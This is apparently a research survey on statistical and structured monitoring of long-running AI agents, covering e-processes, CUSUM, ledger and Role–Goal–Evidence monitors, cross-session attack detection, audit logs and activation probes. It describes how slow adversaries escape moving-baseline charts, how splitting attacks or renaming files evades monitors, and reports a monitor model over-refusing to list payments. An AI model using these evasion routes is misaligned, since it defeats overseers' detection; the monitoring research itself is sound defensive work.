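An e-process is a measure of evidence that a monitor can check any number of times. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) defines it as a process that is never negative and that, if nothing has changed, has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the monitor decides to stop. By Ville's inequality, if nothing has changed, the chance that the e-process ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*. An alarm set at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over a run of any length.

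One way to build an e-process is to treat it as a gambler's wealth. Suppose the coding agent normally skips its tests after 10% of edits, and the monitor tests whether the rate has risen to 15%. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. It multiplies its wealth by 0.15/0.10 = 1.5 after each edit where the agent skips the tests, and by 0.85/0.90 ≈ 0.944 after each edit where the agent runs them. At the normal rate, the average factor is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 = 1, so the monitor's expected wealth stays at 1. If the rate really is 15%, its wealth typically reaches 20 after about 245 edits.

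The weakness of this simple version is that the monitor's wealth shrinks before any drift begins. After 1,000 normal edits, its wealth would typically be about 0.00002, and getting back to 1 would take nearly 900 edits of real drift.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use a standard remedy, which is to start a new bet at every step and add up the wealth from all of them. The sum still needs only one stored number:

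*M*(*t*) = (1 + *M*(*t*−1))·(1 + *λ*·*r*(*t*)).

The return *r*(*t*) averages zero or less when nothing has changed, and *λ* is the fraction staked. Old losses no longer hold back new bets, but the guarantee is now about the average time to a false alarm, which is at least 1/*α* steps when the alarm threshold is 1/*α*. A monitor that runs long enough will therefore eventually raise a false alarm.

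Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured how much this control of false alarms matters. The study concerns evaluation pipelines, in which a language model (the judge) scores another system's output. An unannounced update to the judge can change the scores even when the system stays the same. Li therefore had the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of answers that people had already rated, and looked for changes in the gap between its scores and the human ratings.

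An ordinary z-test on recent gaps, rerun after each new gap, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams in a set of assistant responses and 67% in a set of summaries. A betting e-process raised false alarms on 3% of the unchanged assistant streams. When the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the e-process detected the change in 97% of the assistant streams and 83% of the summary streams.

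Li also tested Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM. Li set its threshold using 60 unchanged streams, which kept false alarms at 8% and 3%, but it detected the same change of judge in only 8% of the assistant streams and 40% of the summary streams. The results are strong evidence against naive repeated testing, but weaker evidence of how the methods would rank for monitoring agents, because each stream had 1,200 items and a single abrupt change.

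### What sequential tests have achieved on agents

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested CUSUM on 2,823 agent runs. A small network trained on healthy runs predicted what each step should look like from the text of the output, the model's uncertainty, and details such as the tool called and the time taken. CUSUM then accumulated the prediction errors. Dubey compared this monitor with one that measured how unusual each step was by itself.

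The advantage of accumulating evidence grew with the number of steps after a failure began. In 1,002 runs with deliberately introduced failures, the CUSUM monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when at most three steps remained, 14 points higher with four to eight steps and 40 points higher with nine or more. Its prediction network may account for some of that lead, but accumulation should produce an advantage that grows in this way. In four of the five collections that contained goal drift, the CUSUM monitor also detected between 66% and 86% of those cases.

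These runs were far too short to test drift over thousands of steps, and the monitor did worse on failures that occurred naturally. On AFTraj-2K, a collection from another project, it detected only 4.8% of 771 failures when Dubey allowed false alarms on 5% of healthy runs. It detected 51% of failures with at least nine steps left, compared with 17% for the monitor that judged steps separately, but there were only 53 such failures.

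*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses e-processes to predict whether an agent's final answer will be wrong. After each step, another model estimates the agent's chance of success. E-valuator learns from a few hundred finished runs how these estimates differ between successes and failures, and stops a run when the evidence of failure is strong enough. On six datasets and three agents, it kept false alarms below the chosen limit and caught more failures than the other methods that stayed below it.

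Some of those limits were very loose. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, Sadhuka and colleagues allowed false alarms in up to 40% of successful runs. E-valuator caught 78% of failures and raised false alarms in 31% of successful runs. A single threshold on the model's estimates, set with the same safeguards, caught 36% of failures and raised false alarms in 12% of successful runs. Part of the gap in failures caught is therefore because the simple method raised alarms less readily.

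A later comparison was less favourable to e-valuator. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, found that one well-calibrated threshold caught about as many wrong solutions to mathematics problems as a version of e-valuator with a comparable guarantee, and raised its alarms earlier. They measured delay only in runs that the monitor caught, which favours a method that catches mainly obvious failures. Even so, accumulating evidence offers little when one bad step is enough to reveal a failure. A single threshold detects bursts well, but neither study included slow drift.

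Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, reports the most discouraging results for a single run. Three models tracked budgets, stocks and similar records over 100 turns, and their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. Şenol ran CUSUM and four other detectors on measures such as the coherence of the model's reasoning and the similarity of its repeated answers. None gave an early warning that was reliable across models.

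Part of the explanation is that 100 turns contain little evidence. Suppose a monitor measures the share of correct answers over 20 turns, normal accuracy is 80%, and the monitor checks once with a 5% false alarm rate. Şenol calculates that this monitor can reliably detect a drop in accuracy only if the drop is at least 24 percentage points. If the monitor pools six conversations at the same turn, the smallest drop it can reliably detect is 10 points, and with 18 conversations it is 5 points. Pooling could help a company that runs many copies of one agent if they all drift in the same way, but it would not help with drift that occurs in only one run.

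### When successive scores are correlated

A correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring scores already cuts the whole-run signal in the example to 2.3 standard errors, and a stronger one does more damage. If successive scores have a correlation of *ρ*, which shrinks by the same factor with each further step between them, the standard error of a long average grows by a factor of about

√((1 + *ρ*)/(1 − *ρ*)).

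At *ρ* = 0.9 the factor is √19, or about 4.4. The whole-run signal in the example falls from 4.0 standard errors to about 0.9. If the monitor raises its threshold to keep false alarms at 2.3%, it catches only about 14% of drifting runs. The run would have to be 19 times as long to bring the signal back to 4 standard errors.

Ignoring the correlation would make the CUSUM with a threshold of 125 raise a false alarm roughly every 1,000 steps, when it should raise one every 433,000.

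A monitor can fix the false alarms by predicting each score from the previous one and testing only the prediction error. At *ρ* = 0.9, it would subtract 0.9 times the last score. The errors are uncorrelated, so the usual threshold formulas work again. But the subtraction shrinks the drift from 0.05 to 0.005 while reducing the noise only from 1 to 0.44, and the whole-run signal is still about 0.9 standard errors. Correlated scores contain less evidence about drift, and no choice of statistic can recover the missing evidence.

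E-processes need the same correction. Their guarantee holds even when scores are dependent, as long as the monitor cannot expect to profit from its next bet given the history so far. After a high score, a normal agent with correlated scores will probably produce another, so a monitor that always bets against the long-run average would profit even without drift. Xie recommends defining a change in such streams in terms of how the next score depends on the past.

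### Baselines that move

The calculations so far assume that the monitor knows the agent's normal mean. If the monitor's estimate is even slightly wrong, a statistic that accumulates small differences will also accumulate the error. Suppose the coding agent's normal rate of skipping tests is 13% on a particular project, but the monitor assumes 10% and bets on 15%. Its wealth would typically reach 20 after about 1,000 edits, even if the agent's behavior had not drifted.

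Dubey's monitor failed in this way when the agent changed. With a baseline from runs of Qwen 2.5 7B, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs of Llama 3.1 8B and ranked a failing run above a healthy one only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. With a baseline from healthy Llama runs, it ranked them correctly 88.5% of the time.

A baseline from the start of the same run avoids that mismatch, but only if the agent begins normally. In Şenol's conversations, the decline began at the first turn, so the detectors had no normal period to compare with. The conversations meant to represent stable behaviour collapsed too, so for most settings of the detectors that tracked accuracy, no threshold kept false alarms to 5%.

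Continually re-estimating the baseline, for instance from the last 1,000 steps, prevents many false alarms, but the baseline then absorbs the drift. In the example, the drifted scores differ most from the baseline at step 2,001, when it still consists entirely of normal steps. By step 3,000 it consists entirely of drifted ones, and the difference has disappeared. The CUSUM's expected gain during that period is only about 6 points, and its threshold is 125. For the expected gain to reach 125, the baseline would have to cover about 20,000 steps, twice the length of the run.

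*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) demonstrates the problem with five simulated agents that exchanged answers to questions. The right answers to some questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. A chart with a fixed baseline raised repeated false alarms as they learned, while one that re-estimated its limits from the last 200 rounds mostly did not.

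Helm and colleagues then made one agent give a planted reply with a probability that rose to 75%. When the probability rose over 10 rounds, the moving chart detected the change clearly. When it rose over 800 rounds, the chart's limits moved with the group's behaviour, which stayed largely within them, and the other agents' accuracy declined and did not recover.

They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a slow enough adversary can evade any chart of this kind, and argued that CUSUM has the same weakness if its baseline comes from recent data. They conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate learning and detect every slow adversary. The proof does not cover monitors that have other information, such as a record of which changes the user approved. An approved change of task can shift the scores as much as drift does.

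The model that scores the steps can also change. If a provider updates it during a long run, every score may shift even though the agent behaves as before. Li's fixed set of rated answers addresses this problem, because changes in the system under test can't affect how the judge scores old answers. A monitor of agents could likewise periodically rescore a fixed sample of old steps. If those scores shift, the monitor has changed. Infrequent rescoring can miss the change, however. When Li rescored one of 50 fixed answers after every 20 new items, the method detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 7% of streams.

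### Choosing what to measure

Adding up scores over a run can only amplify a difference that is already present in them. *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026) studies attacks that spread malicious instructions across a long run, where each instruction looks harmless by itself. Running CUSUM on a detector's scores helped only when the detector had scored the malicious steps slightly higher than normal ones.

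The right measure may also be hard to guess. In Şenol's experiment, the similarity between the texts of GPT-4o-mini's repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98 as its accuracy collapsed, probably because the model had settled on a wrong version of the record and kept reasoning from it in much the same way. A monitor watching for a drop in similarity would have missed the failure. Agreement between the final answers in those replies fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but slowly and long after most of the accuracy was lost.

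Measures that take little compute to collect can be weak. Schirmer and colleagues compared the solving model's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra compute, with scores from a model trained to check mathematical steps. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, monitors using token probabilities caught about half of the wrong solutions, while those using the trained checker's scores caught more than 90%.

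Even with a good measure, how quickly CUSUM detects drift depends on the size of drift its designer expected. For a shift of 0.5, the best allowance is 0.25, and a threshold of about 20.6 gives the same 433,000 steps between false alarms as before. This version detects a shift of 0.5 in about 80 steps. But a shift of 0.05 is smaller than the allowance, so the sum keeps falling back to zero, and detection takes about 76,000 steps on average instead of 4,250.

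Intermittent drift causes a milder form of the same problem. If the agent drifts by 0.05 in only half its steps, the mean shift is 0.025. That equals the allowance in the original version, and the average delay grows to about 16,000 steps.

A monitor can track many behaviours at once without a proportional increase in delay. Suppose it tracks 100 independent behaviours, each with its own CUSUM, and keeps the overall rate of false alarms the same as for one. The thresholds have to rise from 125 to about 217, which raises the average delay in detecting a shift of 0.05 from 4,250 to about 7,900 steps. The delay less than doubles, and the monitor still stores only 100 numbers. In a 10,000-step run, however, the extra delay could push many alarms past the end of the run.

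Somebody still has to list the 100 behaviours. Zhou and colleagues try to avoid this by learning what to measure as the data arrive. In one version, a language model reads past items, suggests yes-or-no questions that might separate old items from new ones, and bets on the most promising. The guarantee against false alarms still holds, at least approximately, because each bet uses only earlier items and the method compares every new item with a separate set of normal examples. In their experiments, thirty normal examples were enough.

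One test of the method used restaurant reviews in which the share mentioning ambience rose from 52% to 88%. The language model found the right question and detected the change faster than monitors whose measure was fixed in advance. One of those monitors had a description of the true change but was still slow, because the description's numerical representation matched the change poorly. Adaptive methods were also faster at detecting a real software update from AI-written clinical notes.

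Learning the measure takes extra memory. The wealth is a single number, but the method must also store past items, or some representation of them, because it returns to them to work out what has changed. The experiments used separate documents, which Zhou and colleagues treated as independent, and the changes were much larger than a shift of 0.05.

To detect the three supplier payments that together break a spending limit, the monitor needs a separate total for each supplier, along with the rule and any approvals. A running average would not reveal them, whichever measure it tracked.

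## Structured records that a monitor updates as it reads

A structured record stores each piece of information in its own fixed field. To catch split payments, for example, a monitor can keep fields for supplier totals, spending limits and approvals. Some fields hold facts, such as a rule or the name of an approved supplier. Others hold counters, such as the number of skipped test runs, or scores, such as how far the agent's recent steps have departed from the task. After each step the agent takes, the monitor updates only the fields that the step affects.

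When the agent pays a supplier $4,000, for instance, the monitor adds the payment to that supplier's total. If the total was already $8,000, it now exceeds the $10,000 limit, and the monitor can raise an alarm at once, even if the first payment was thousands of steps earlier. The record grows with the number of suppliers and rules, not with the number of steps. At 20 tokens per supplier, totals for 1,000 suppliers would take 20,000 tokens.

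Ordinary software can make many of these updates. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) describes a record for coding agents that lists every file read, edit and command, and needs no language model besides the agent. The software uses this record to flag for the agent any earlier observations that a later edit may have made out of date. This is meant to save the agent redundant work, but a monitor could count edits and test runs from the same events. Other updates need a language model, for example to decide whether an email from the user counts as approval. If the model gets that wrong, the error stays in the record and affects every later check that relies on it.

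### Ledger-based monitoring

In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues divide monitoring into two stages. In the first, a language model reads the whole history and fills in a short form, the ledger, with facts about one possible kind of violation. The prompt describes the task as parsing a log and does not mention suspicion. In the second stage, another model reads only the ledger and rates the run from 1 (not suspicious) to 5.

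The agent had to work out from a user's emails how much she owed each of her friends and then pay them. The researchers lengthened recorded runs to more than 50,000 tokens by inserting harmless email and file searches. They then tested four kinds of violation.

| Test | What the agent was supposed to do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Pay jake.thompson@gmail.com | Paid jake.thompsom@gmail.com |
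| Tracking | Pay the logistics lead, whom a file identifies as Jake | Paid Olivia |
| Structuring | Not make a prohibited transfer of $9,500 | Made three transfers of $3,100 |
| Constraints | Pay only for the resort | Paid $500 from the dining budget |

Each run with a violation had a matching run without one. The suspicion gap is the average rating of the runs with violations minus the average rating of the runs without, so a monitor that can't tell them apart has a gap of 0. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the whole run and rated it directly, the gap fell to about 0 on runs longer than 50,000 tokens. With ledgers, the gap stayed above 1.5 in most of the tests. Ledgers improved results on the constraints test for all seven Claude models in the study, but the weakest, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gained little on the harder tests.

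The ledger also prevented refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not refuse to list the split payments, but when it had to judge them directly, it refused in 80% to 100% of runs, depending on their length, apparently because it took the question as a request for help with money laundering.

These gains may come as much from more specific instructions as from the ledger. Each of the four tests had its own extraction prompt, with instructions such as verifying the recipient (for retrieval) or listing every payment in a recurring group (for structuring). The model that rated runs directly had only a general instruction to look for concerning behaviour. Xu's monitors improved by about 25 percentage points when he told them what to check, without any ledger. A fairer comparison would have given both monitors the same specific instructions.

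The two stages also did not fully separate facts from judgement. In three of the tests, the ledger already contained a verdict of "pass" or "fail", and the second model's instructions linked a pass to a rating of 1 and a fail to a rating of 4 or 5. Only the structuring ledger left the judgement to the second stage. It held a category, a count and a list of payments, and its neutral wording sometimes hid the problem. The second model received a list of similar payments with nothing to indicate that the agent had split them to avoid a prohibition. Putting the rule next to the total would probably have helped.

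The first stage still reads the whole history, so the method as tested doesn't help with a run that exceeds the model's context window. Some of the ledgers would be easy to build piece by piece, since a monitor can add each payment to a list and discard the step it came from. The tracking test is harder, because the file that identifies Jake as the logistics lead may appear thousands of steps before anyone asks the agent to pay the logistics lead. To catch the error, the monitor has to record who holds each role before it can tell whether the role will matter.

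### Comparing every step with the task

The Role–Goal–Evidence monitor in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* updates its record at every step. It tracks whether the agent stays within its assigned role, whether it still pursues the user's goal, and whether its actions are based on evidence that the user supplied or the agent observed.

Before the run starts, a language model turns the user's request into a list of two to six requirements, each with the evidence that would show it was met. At each step, the model reads the agent's latest action and result and fills in a form by choosing from fixed labels. For example, it can label the action's fit with the agent's role as fully consistent, mildly unusual, weakly consistent or inconsistent. It also proposes which requirements the step may have met, but the software marks a requirement as met only if the step contains observable evidence.

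Everything after that is arithmetic. Fixed tables turn the labels into numbers, and fixed formulas turn the numbers into three deviations between 0 and 1, for role, goal and evidence. The step's overall deviation, *u*(*t*), is roughly the average of the three, with an extra amount if all three exceed 0.4. The monitor accumulates these deviations by the rule

*s*(*t*) = *γ*·*s*(*t*−1) + *u*(*t*), with *γ* = 0.85.

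It raises an alarm if *s*(*t*) reaches 0.65 or a single *u*(*t*) reaches 0.75. A few other rules cover cases such as continued work after the task is complete.

In one test, the user wanted the computer's volume set to maximum. The agent did this in four steps and then kept checking and confirming. The fifth step had a deviation of 0.47 and the sixth 0.38, so neither was high enough to raise an alarm by itself. But the accumulated score after the sixth step was 0.85 × 0.47 + 0.38 ≈ 0.78, which was above the threshold. A reviewer can trace such an alarm back to the labels that caused it, which is harder when a language model just gives a verdict.

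### How well the Role–Goal–Evidence monitor worked

The researchers tested the monitor on 248 runs involving desktop software, financial documents and hospital records. In 81 of them, the agent drifted from the task at a known step. When GPT-4o or Qwen3.5-9B, the two larger models tested, filled in the form, the monitor's F1 score for drift was above 93% on all three kinds of task. F1 combines the share of drifting runs that the monitor caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. The monitor raised false alarms on at most 4.2% of harmless runs.

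The Role–Goal–Evidence monitor also responded to the task and not just to unusual-looking actions. Its scores rose sharply when the researchers replaced the task descriptions of harmless runs with different ones. It averaged 86.2% for drift across all three models, compared with 29.5% for AgentAuditor, an existing monitor that read each complete run but judged only whether it was safe. As with the ledgers, part of this advantage comes from what the monitor was asked to judge.

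Another 87 runs were superficially consistent with the task. The agent appeared to make progress but left requirements unmet, relied on weak evidence or carried on after finishing. For these runs, the median F1 across the nine combinations of model and task type was only 18.2%. GPT-4o scored 98.4% on desktop tasks, where the screen usually shows when a task is complete, but it caught only 2 of 56 such runs on financial and clinical tasks, where the agent mostly reads and reasons. Extra checking on those tasks looks much like a good analyst's care. The researchers conclude that a monitor can't reliably tell the two apart unless the environment gives it more information about when a task is complete.

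To show that checking single steps was not enough, the researchers used a separate set of 216 runs. In half, the agent misused ordinary system tools, for example to install a backdoor, and the other half were harmless. They tried nine measures of individual steps with three models. The best reached an AUC of 73.49%, meaning that it scored a step from a drifting run higher than a step from a normal run about 73% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Scores for role, goal and evidence reached at least 97% on the same runs. But this comparison favours those three scores because they had to classify only whole runs, while the other measures had to classify every step, and steps from before the drift began in a drifting run were also counted as drifted.

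### Whether its record would be enough for a long run

The test runs averaged 7.9 steps, and the longest had 18. Most of the drift was abrupt, because the researchers had told the agent to depart from the task at a chosen step. In one run, the deviation jumped from 0.00 to 0.93 between the fourth and fifth steps, which set off the single-step alarm without any accumulation. With Qwen3.5-9B, the average delay before an alarm was less than one step on each kind of task. The results are good evidence that comparing steps with the task works, but they only weakly support the claim that the accumulated score can detect slow drift.

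The accumulation rule also discounts old steps quickly. With *γ* = 0.85, a step's contribution halves about every four steps. If every step has the same deviation *u*, the accumulated score settles at *u*/(1 − 0.85), so a steady deviation below 0.0975 never reaches the threshold of 0.65, however long the run. This prevents small, harmless deviations from causing alarms, but it can also miss slow drift made up of deviations just as small.

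The rule is equivalent to an exponentially weighted average that gives the newest score a weight of 0.15. In the 10,000-step example, drift would move this average by only 0.18 of its standard deviations, compared with 2.2 for a weight of 0.001. Raising *γ* to 0.999 would lower the weight to 0.001 and give the monitor a longer memory. But then even a normal deviation of 0.01 per step would eventually bring the accumulated score to 10, so the designers would have to raise the threshold or subtract the normal level at each step, as CUSUM does.

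The language model that fills in the form sees earlier steps as well as the record and the latest step. The experiments therefore can't show how well the monitor would work if it had to rely on the record for everything before the latest step, as it would have to once the history no longer fit in the model's context window. Testing this would require runs of thousands of steps and a model that sees only the record and the latest step.

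Token use is another obstacle. Filling in the form took between 3,600 and 4,700 tokens per step, mostly for the prompt. At 4,000 tokens per step, monitoring a 10,000-step run would take 40 million tokens, eight times as many as the 5 million in the history. That is still far fewer than the 25 billion needed to reread the history after every step, provided the prompt doesn't grow as the run gets longer.

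### Linking evidence across accounts and sessions

Evidence can also be spread over many sessions, each harmless when read alone. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an attack in which one model divided a hacking task into parts that looked like ordinary engineering and gave each part to a separate agent, as if through different user accounts.

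Their monitor first rates each request for suspicion, then converts the request and its context into a vector. It adds the request to the group of earlier requests with the most similar vectors, or starts a new group if none is close enough. The monitor keeps each group's most suspicious transcripts. When enough of these have high ratings, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one attack. The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests because it rarely runs that last step.

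When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 10 to 1, the monitor caught 81.1% to 87.2% of attacks and wrongly blocked 2.35% to 3.09% of harmless conversations. A monitor that judged each session separately caught 75.0% and wrongly blocked 2.72%. At 100 to 1, the first monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and the second caught 55% when each wrongly blocked 1.47% of harmless conversations. The stored record grew in proportion to the number of groups.

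People who spent two months trying to defeat an early version found that renaming files could spread an attack across several groups, so Brown and colleagues had the monitor check several related groups for each request.

This design would help with drift only if some sessions looked moderately suspicious. Because each group keeps its highest-rated transcripts, a tiny increase in every rating would hardly change what the language model reads. In the tests, the monitor flagged harmful requests at a higher rate as related activity built up across sessions. Within one conversation, the rate rose over the first few thousand tokens but not after that.

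### Predicting trouble from the current state

A monitor can also use a record to estimate what the agent will do next. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts chosen by experts. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for too long. Each combination of answers is a state. The software counts how often one state follows another in recorded runs. In one example, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 steps that began with the stove off and the robot in the kitchen, so the estimated probability of that transition is about 17%.

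The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. The software uses it to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes if this falls below a chosen threshold. It can calculate this probability for every state in advance, so checking a step during the run takes less than 50 milliseconds with up to 32 states.

In simulated household tasks, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs without the monitor. When the monitor stopped the agent whenever the chance of staying safe fell below 90%, that rate dropped to 2.6%, but the agent completed only 10.4% of tasks instead of 59.4%. When the monitor warned the agent instead of stopping it, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 47.7% of tasks. In a driving simulator, the monitor warned of a collision up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but the alarm threshold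 that produced this result also caused a false alarm in every safe scenario. With no false alarms, the longest warning was 15.84 seconds.

The Markov assumption is strong because it requires the current state to contain all the information in the history that is relevant to predicting the future. The researchers warn that if the chosen facts leave out something relevant, such as a delayed effect, the predictions will be wrong. This is why the household example needs a fact about how long the robot has been away from the kitchen. Without it, a robot that has been gone for one minute would be in the same state as one that has been gone for nine.

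Slow drift also breaks the assumption, because it changes the probabilities themselves. *ProbGuard* learns its probabilities before the run and doesn't update them, so if a coding agent starts skipping 15% of its tests instead of 10%, the monitor would still make the same prediction from each state. A modified version could count transitions during the run and compare them with the original probabilities. If a Markov chain describes the agent well, these counts and the starting state preserve all the evidence about its probabilities, and a chain with eight states needs only 64 counts.

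### Pointers back to the full log

A record leaves out some details however well its designers choose the fields, so the monitor can store a pointer with each entry, such as the numbers of the steps it came from. If the record shows 300 skipped test runs, a reviewer can open those 300 steps and check whether the agent had a good reason. The reviewer can also use CUSUM's estimate of when drift began to decide where in the log to start reading. A reviewer can recover omitted details this way, but only if something in the record gives the reviewer a reason to look.

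*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes a detailed record of this kind. Whenever information moves into or out of the agent's context, the software writes a short entry with the time, the source, any approval in force, and a pointer to the full text. After a compaction, for example, the entry lists which of the user's rules the summary kept and which it dropped.

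Each entry also includes a hash of the text, a short code that would almost certainly change if even one character were different. It includes the previous entry's hash too, which links the entries in a chain that breaks if someone alters or deletes an old one. The agent must not be able to write to the log, or it could add false entries. The chain doesn't protect against an operator who can rewrite the whole log, and it can't reveal an action that the software never recorded.

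Text takes fairly little storage. At about four bytes per token, a run of 4.8 million tokens takes up roughly 20 megabytes, and a company keeping 1,000 such runs a day would accumulate about 7 terabytes in a year. Screenshots would take much more. Each pointer adds little, but a record with a pointer for every step grows with the run. To keep the record short, a monitor could store pointers only for exceptions, such as the skipped tests.

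Privacy is a harder problem, because a full log may contain passwords, customers' messages and confidential code. Shah and Kathrotia suggest encrypting the full text or restricting access to it, and replacing identifiers in the entries with hashes computed with a secret key. They also say that a company must keep the original text for as long as the agent's long-term memory contains anything derived from it. That could conflict with a customer's request to delete their data. If the company deletes the text, the pointer no longer works, and the hash shows only that the text once existed.

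Routine monitoring doesn't always need the sensitive text. In an example in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a monitor saw only events such as "approval given" or "report sent", never the passwords or the reports, and still blocked a repair when approval was missing or out of date. The example had only four runs, but it shows that a company can let the monitor read the short record and keep the full log for investigations. The monitor for distributed attacks can't work this way, because in its final step a language model has to read transcripts from several customers' accounts together.

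### Problems that the designers did not expect

The most serious objection to structured records is that they capture only what somebody thought to include. A count of test runs won't show that the agent's commit messages have become less accurate. A prose summary can at least include something unexpected.

Nagarajan and colleagues provide some evidence that a general set of fields can hold the answers to questions nobody had asked when the record was written. Their models wrote an account of each run before seeing the policies that a monitor would later check. One format had seven fixed sections, including a list of actions that changed something, a count of operations and the user's explicit restrictions. On four policies that required combining several facts, a monitor using these accounts averaged 0.705, compared with 0.706 when it used the full runs and 0.5 for guessing.

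The monitor's scores varied widely between policies. With the structured accounts, it did better than with the full runs at finding emails to people the user had never mentioned (0.727, compared with 0.591) and payments totalling more than $100 (0.969, compared with 0.924). But it did worse when the agent had put an address the user had never mentioned into a spreadsheet, scoring 0.514, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.642 with the full runs. With a list of tool calls, addresses and amounts that ordinary software had extracted, the monitor did best on the spreadsheets, at 0.719, but no better than guessing on the emails. With the plain prose accounts, it averaged 0.777.

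Broader fields reduce the problem. The Role–Goal–Evidence monitor's form records whether a step serves the task, which covers many violations that nobody has listed, and the same form worked for desktop, financial and clinical tasks. But broad fields depend more on a language model's judgement, which was unreliable when an agent's extra work looked reasonable. Narrow rules have a practical drawback too. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), developers often have to write multi-step rules separately for each application, in code that is hard to check or reuse.

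The log may also lack the information needed to fill in a field. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent records through a monitor that checks rules about the order of events. The records rarely included approvals and never included times, so the monitor could do little more than flag risky kinds of action.

The objection is strongest for slow drift. A free-text field for anything unusual may catch a single striking action, but the monitor can detect an unexpected trend only if it was already counting whatever was changing. Counting many ordinary things, such as how often the agent uses each tool or asks the user a question, would catch some of these trends with little extra work.

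For the rest, reviewers can go back to the retained log. If they begin to suspect after 10,000 steps that the commit messages are becoming less accurate, they can add a field for accuracy and have a model read the log once, in pieces, to fill it in from the start. At 500 tokens per step, the model would read about 5 million tokens. But someone has to suspect the trend first, and by then the agent may have been drifting for thousands of steps.

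## Running statistics of an agent's internal activations

An agent's activations reflect many things at once, such as the topic, the tone and the instructions the agent is following, so they may contain evidence of trends that nobody thought to track. A running statistic of the activations might preserve that evidence over a long history.

### What a monitor could accumulate

For every token, each layer of a language model computes an activation, which is a vector of several thousand numbers. A monitor could take a direction, which is a vector chosen to represent some property such as caution, and average the projections of the activations onto it. Each projection is a single number that measures how far an activation points in that direction. The monitor could instead average the scores of a probe, which learns its weights from labelled examples. It could also average the activations themselves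 and measure how far the mean lies from a baseline taken from normal runs.

Keeping every activation would take a lot of storage. If a layer has 5,000 dimensions and each number takes two bytes, its activations over a million tokens take up about 10 GB. Their mean vector takes up about 20 KB, even at four bytes per number to limit rounding errors, and the text of those tokens takes up about 4 MB. A company can therefore keep the full text, but it would probably have to summarise the activations while the agent runs, or recompute them later by running the model on the log.

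Reading the activations takes little extra computing. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, captured the activations from one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. This caused no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time, and a 0.067% delay when it handled eight together.

The mean vector has an advantage over a single running score. For a linear probe with weights *w* and offset *b*, the average score over *n* activations is

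(1/*n*)·Σ(*w*·*x*ᵢ + *b*) = *w*·*m* + *b*,

where *m* is the mean of the activations *x*ᵢ. A monitor that has kept only the mean can therefore work out, without going back to the log, the average score for any linear probe at that layer, including one that researchers develop after the run. If it saves a separate mean for every 100 steps, a 10,000-step run takes up only 2 MB, and the monitor can also see roughly when a score changed.

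A running mean smooths out brief spikes and doesn't record how much the activations vary. Long inputs can also dominate it. If the agent loads a 50,000-token file in one step, an average over tokens gives that step as much weight as 100 steps of 500 tokens. A monitor can reduce this problem by including only tokens the agent wrote and averaging within each step before averaging across steps.

### How the combining rule affects detection

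Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, show that how well a probe works depends heavily on the rule for combining its scores. Working at Google DeepMind, they trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs, but also tested them on inputs of up to about a million tokens, in which an attack request came before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code.

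| Method | Long inputs: attacks missed | Long inputs: false alarms | Conversations: attacks missed | Conversations: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Maximum of a short moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Selected rolling probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

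Taking the mean failed on long inputs because harmless tokens diluted the attack. Taking the maximum of a moving average avoids the dilution, but harmless text has more chances to produce a high score in a longer input. The selected probe computes a learned weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result.

Training on long inputs also helped. A probe that learned how to weight tokens missed 87.9% of attacks in long inputs when trained on short ones, but only 1.3% when trained on long ones. Training on long inputs cost 22 times as much.

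The attacks in the long inputs were bursts, so the ranking may not hold for slow drift. The moving average gave half its weight to the newest token. In the 10,000-step example, the agent's drift shifts an average with that weight by only 0.09 of its standard deviations, but it shifts the mean of the whole run by 4 standard errors. The multi-turn conversations are closer to a slow build-up, because the user started with harmless or ambiguous requests and escalated. But they ended with openly malicious requests, which a monitor could detect without combining weak evidence from earlier turns.

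### What activations add to the text

Gao points out that a fixed model computes its activations entirely from its input, so a perfect reader with all of that text would learn nothing more about the agent's behaviour from the activations. The data-processing inequality follows the same reasoning. Activations are useful in practice because real monitors read imperfectly and have limited computing power.

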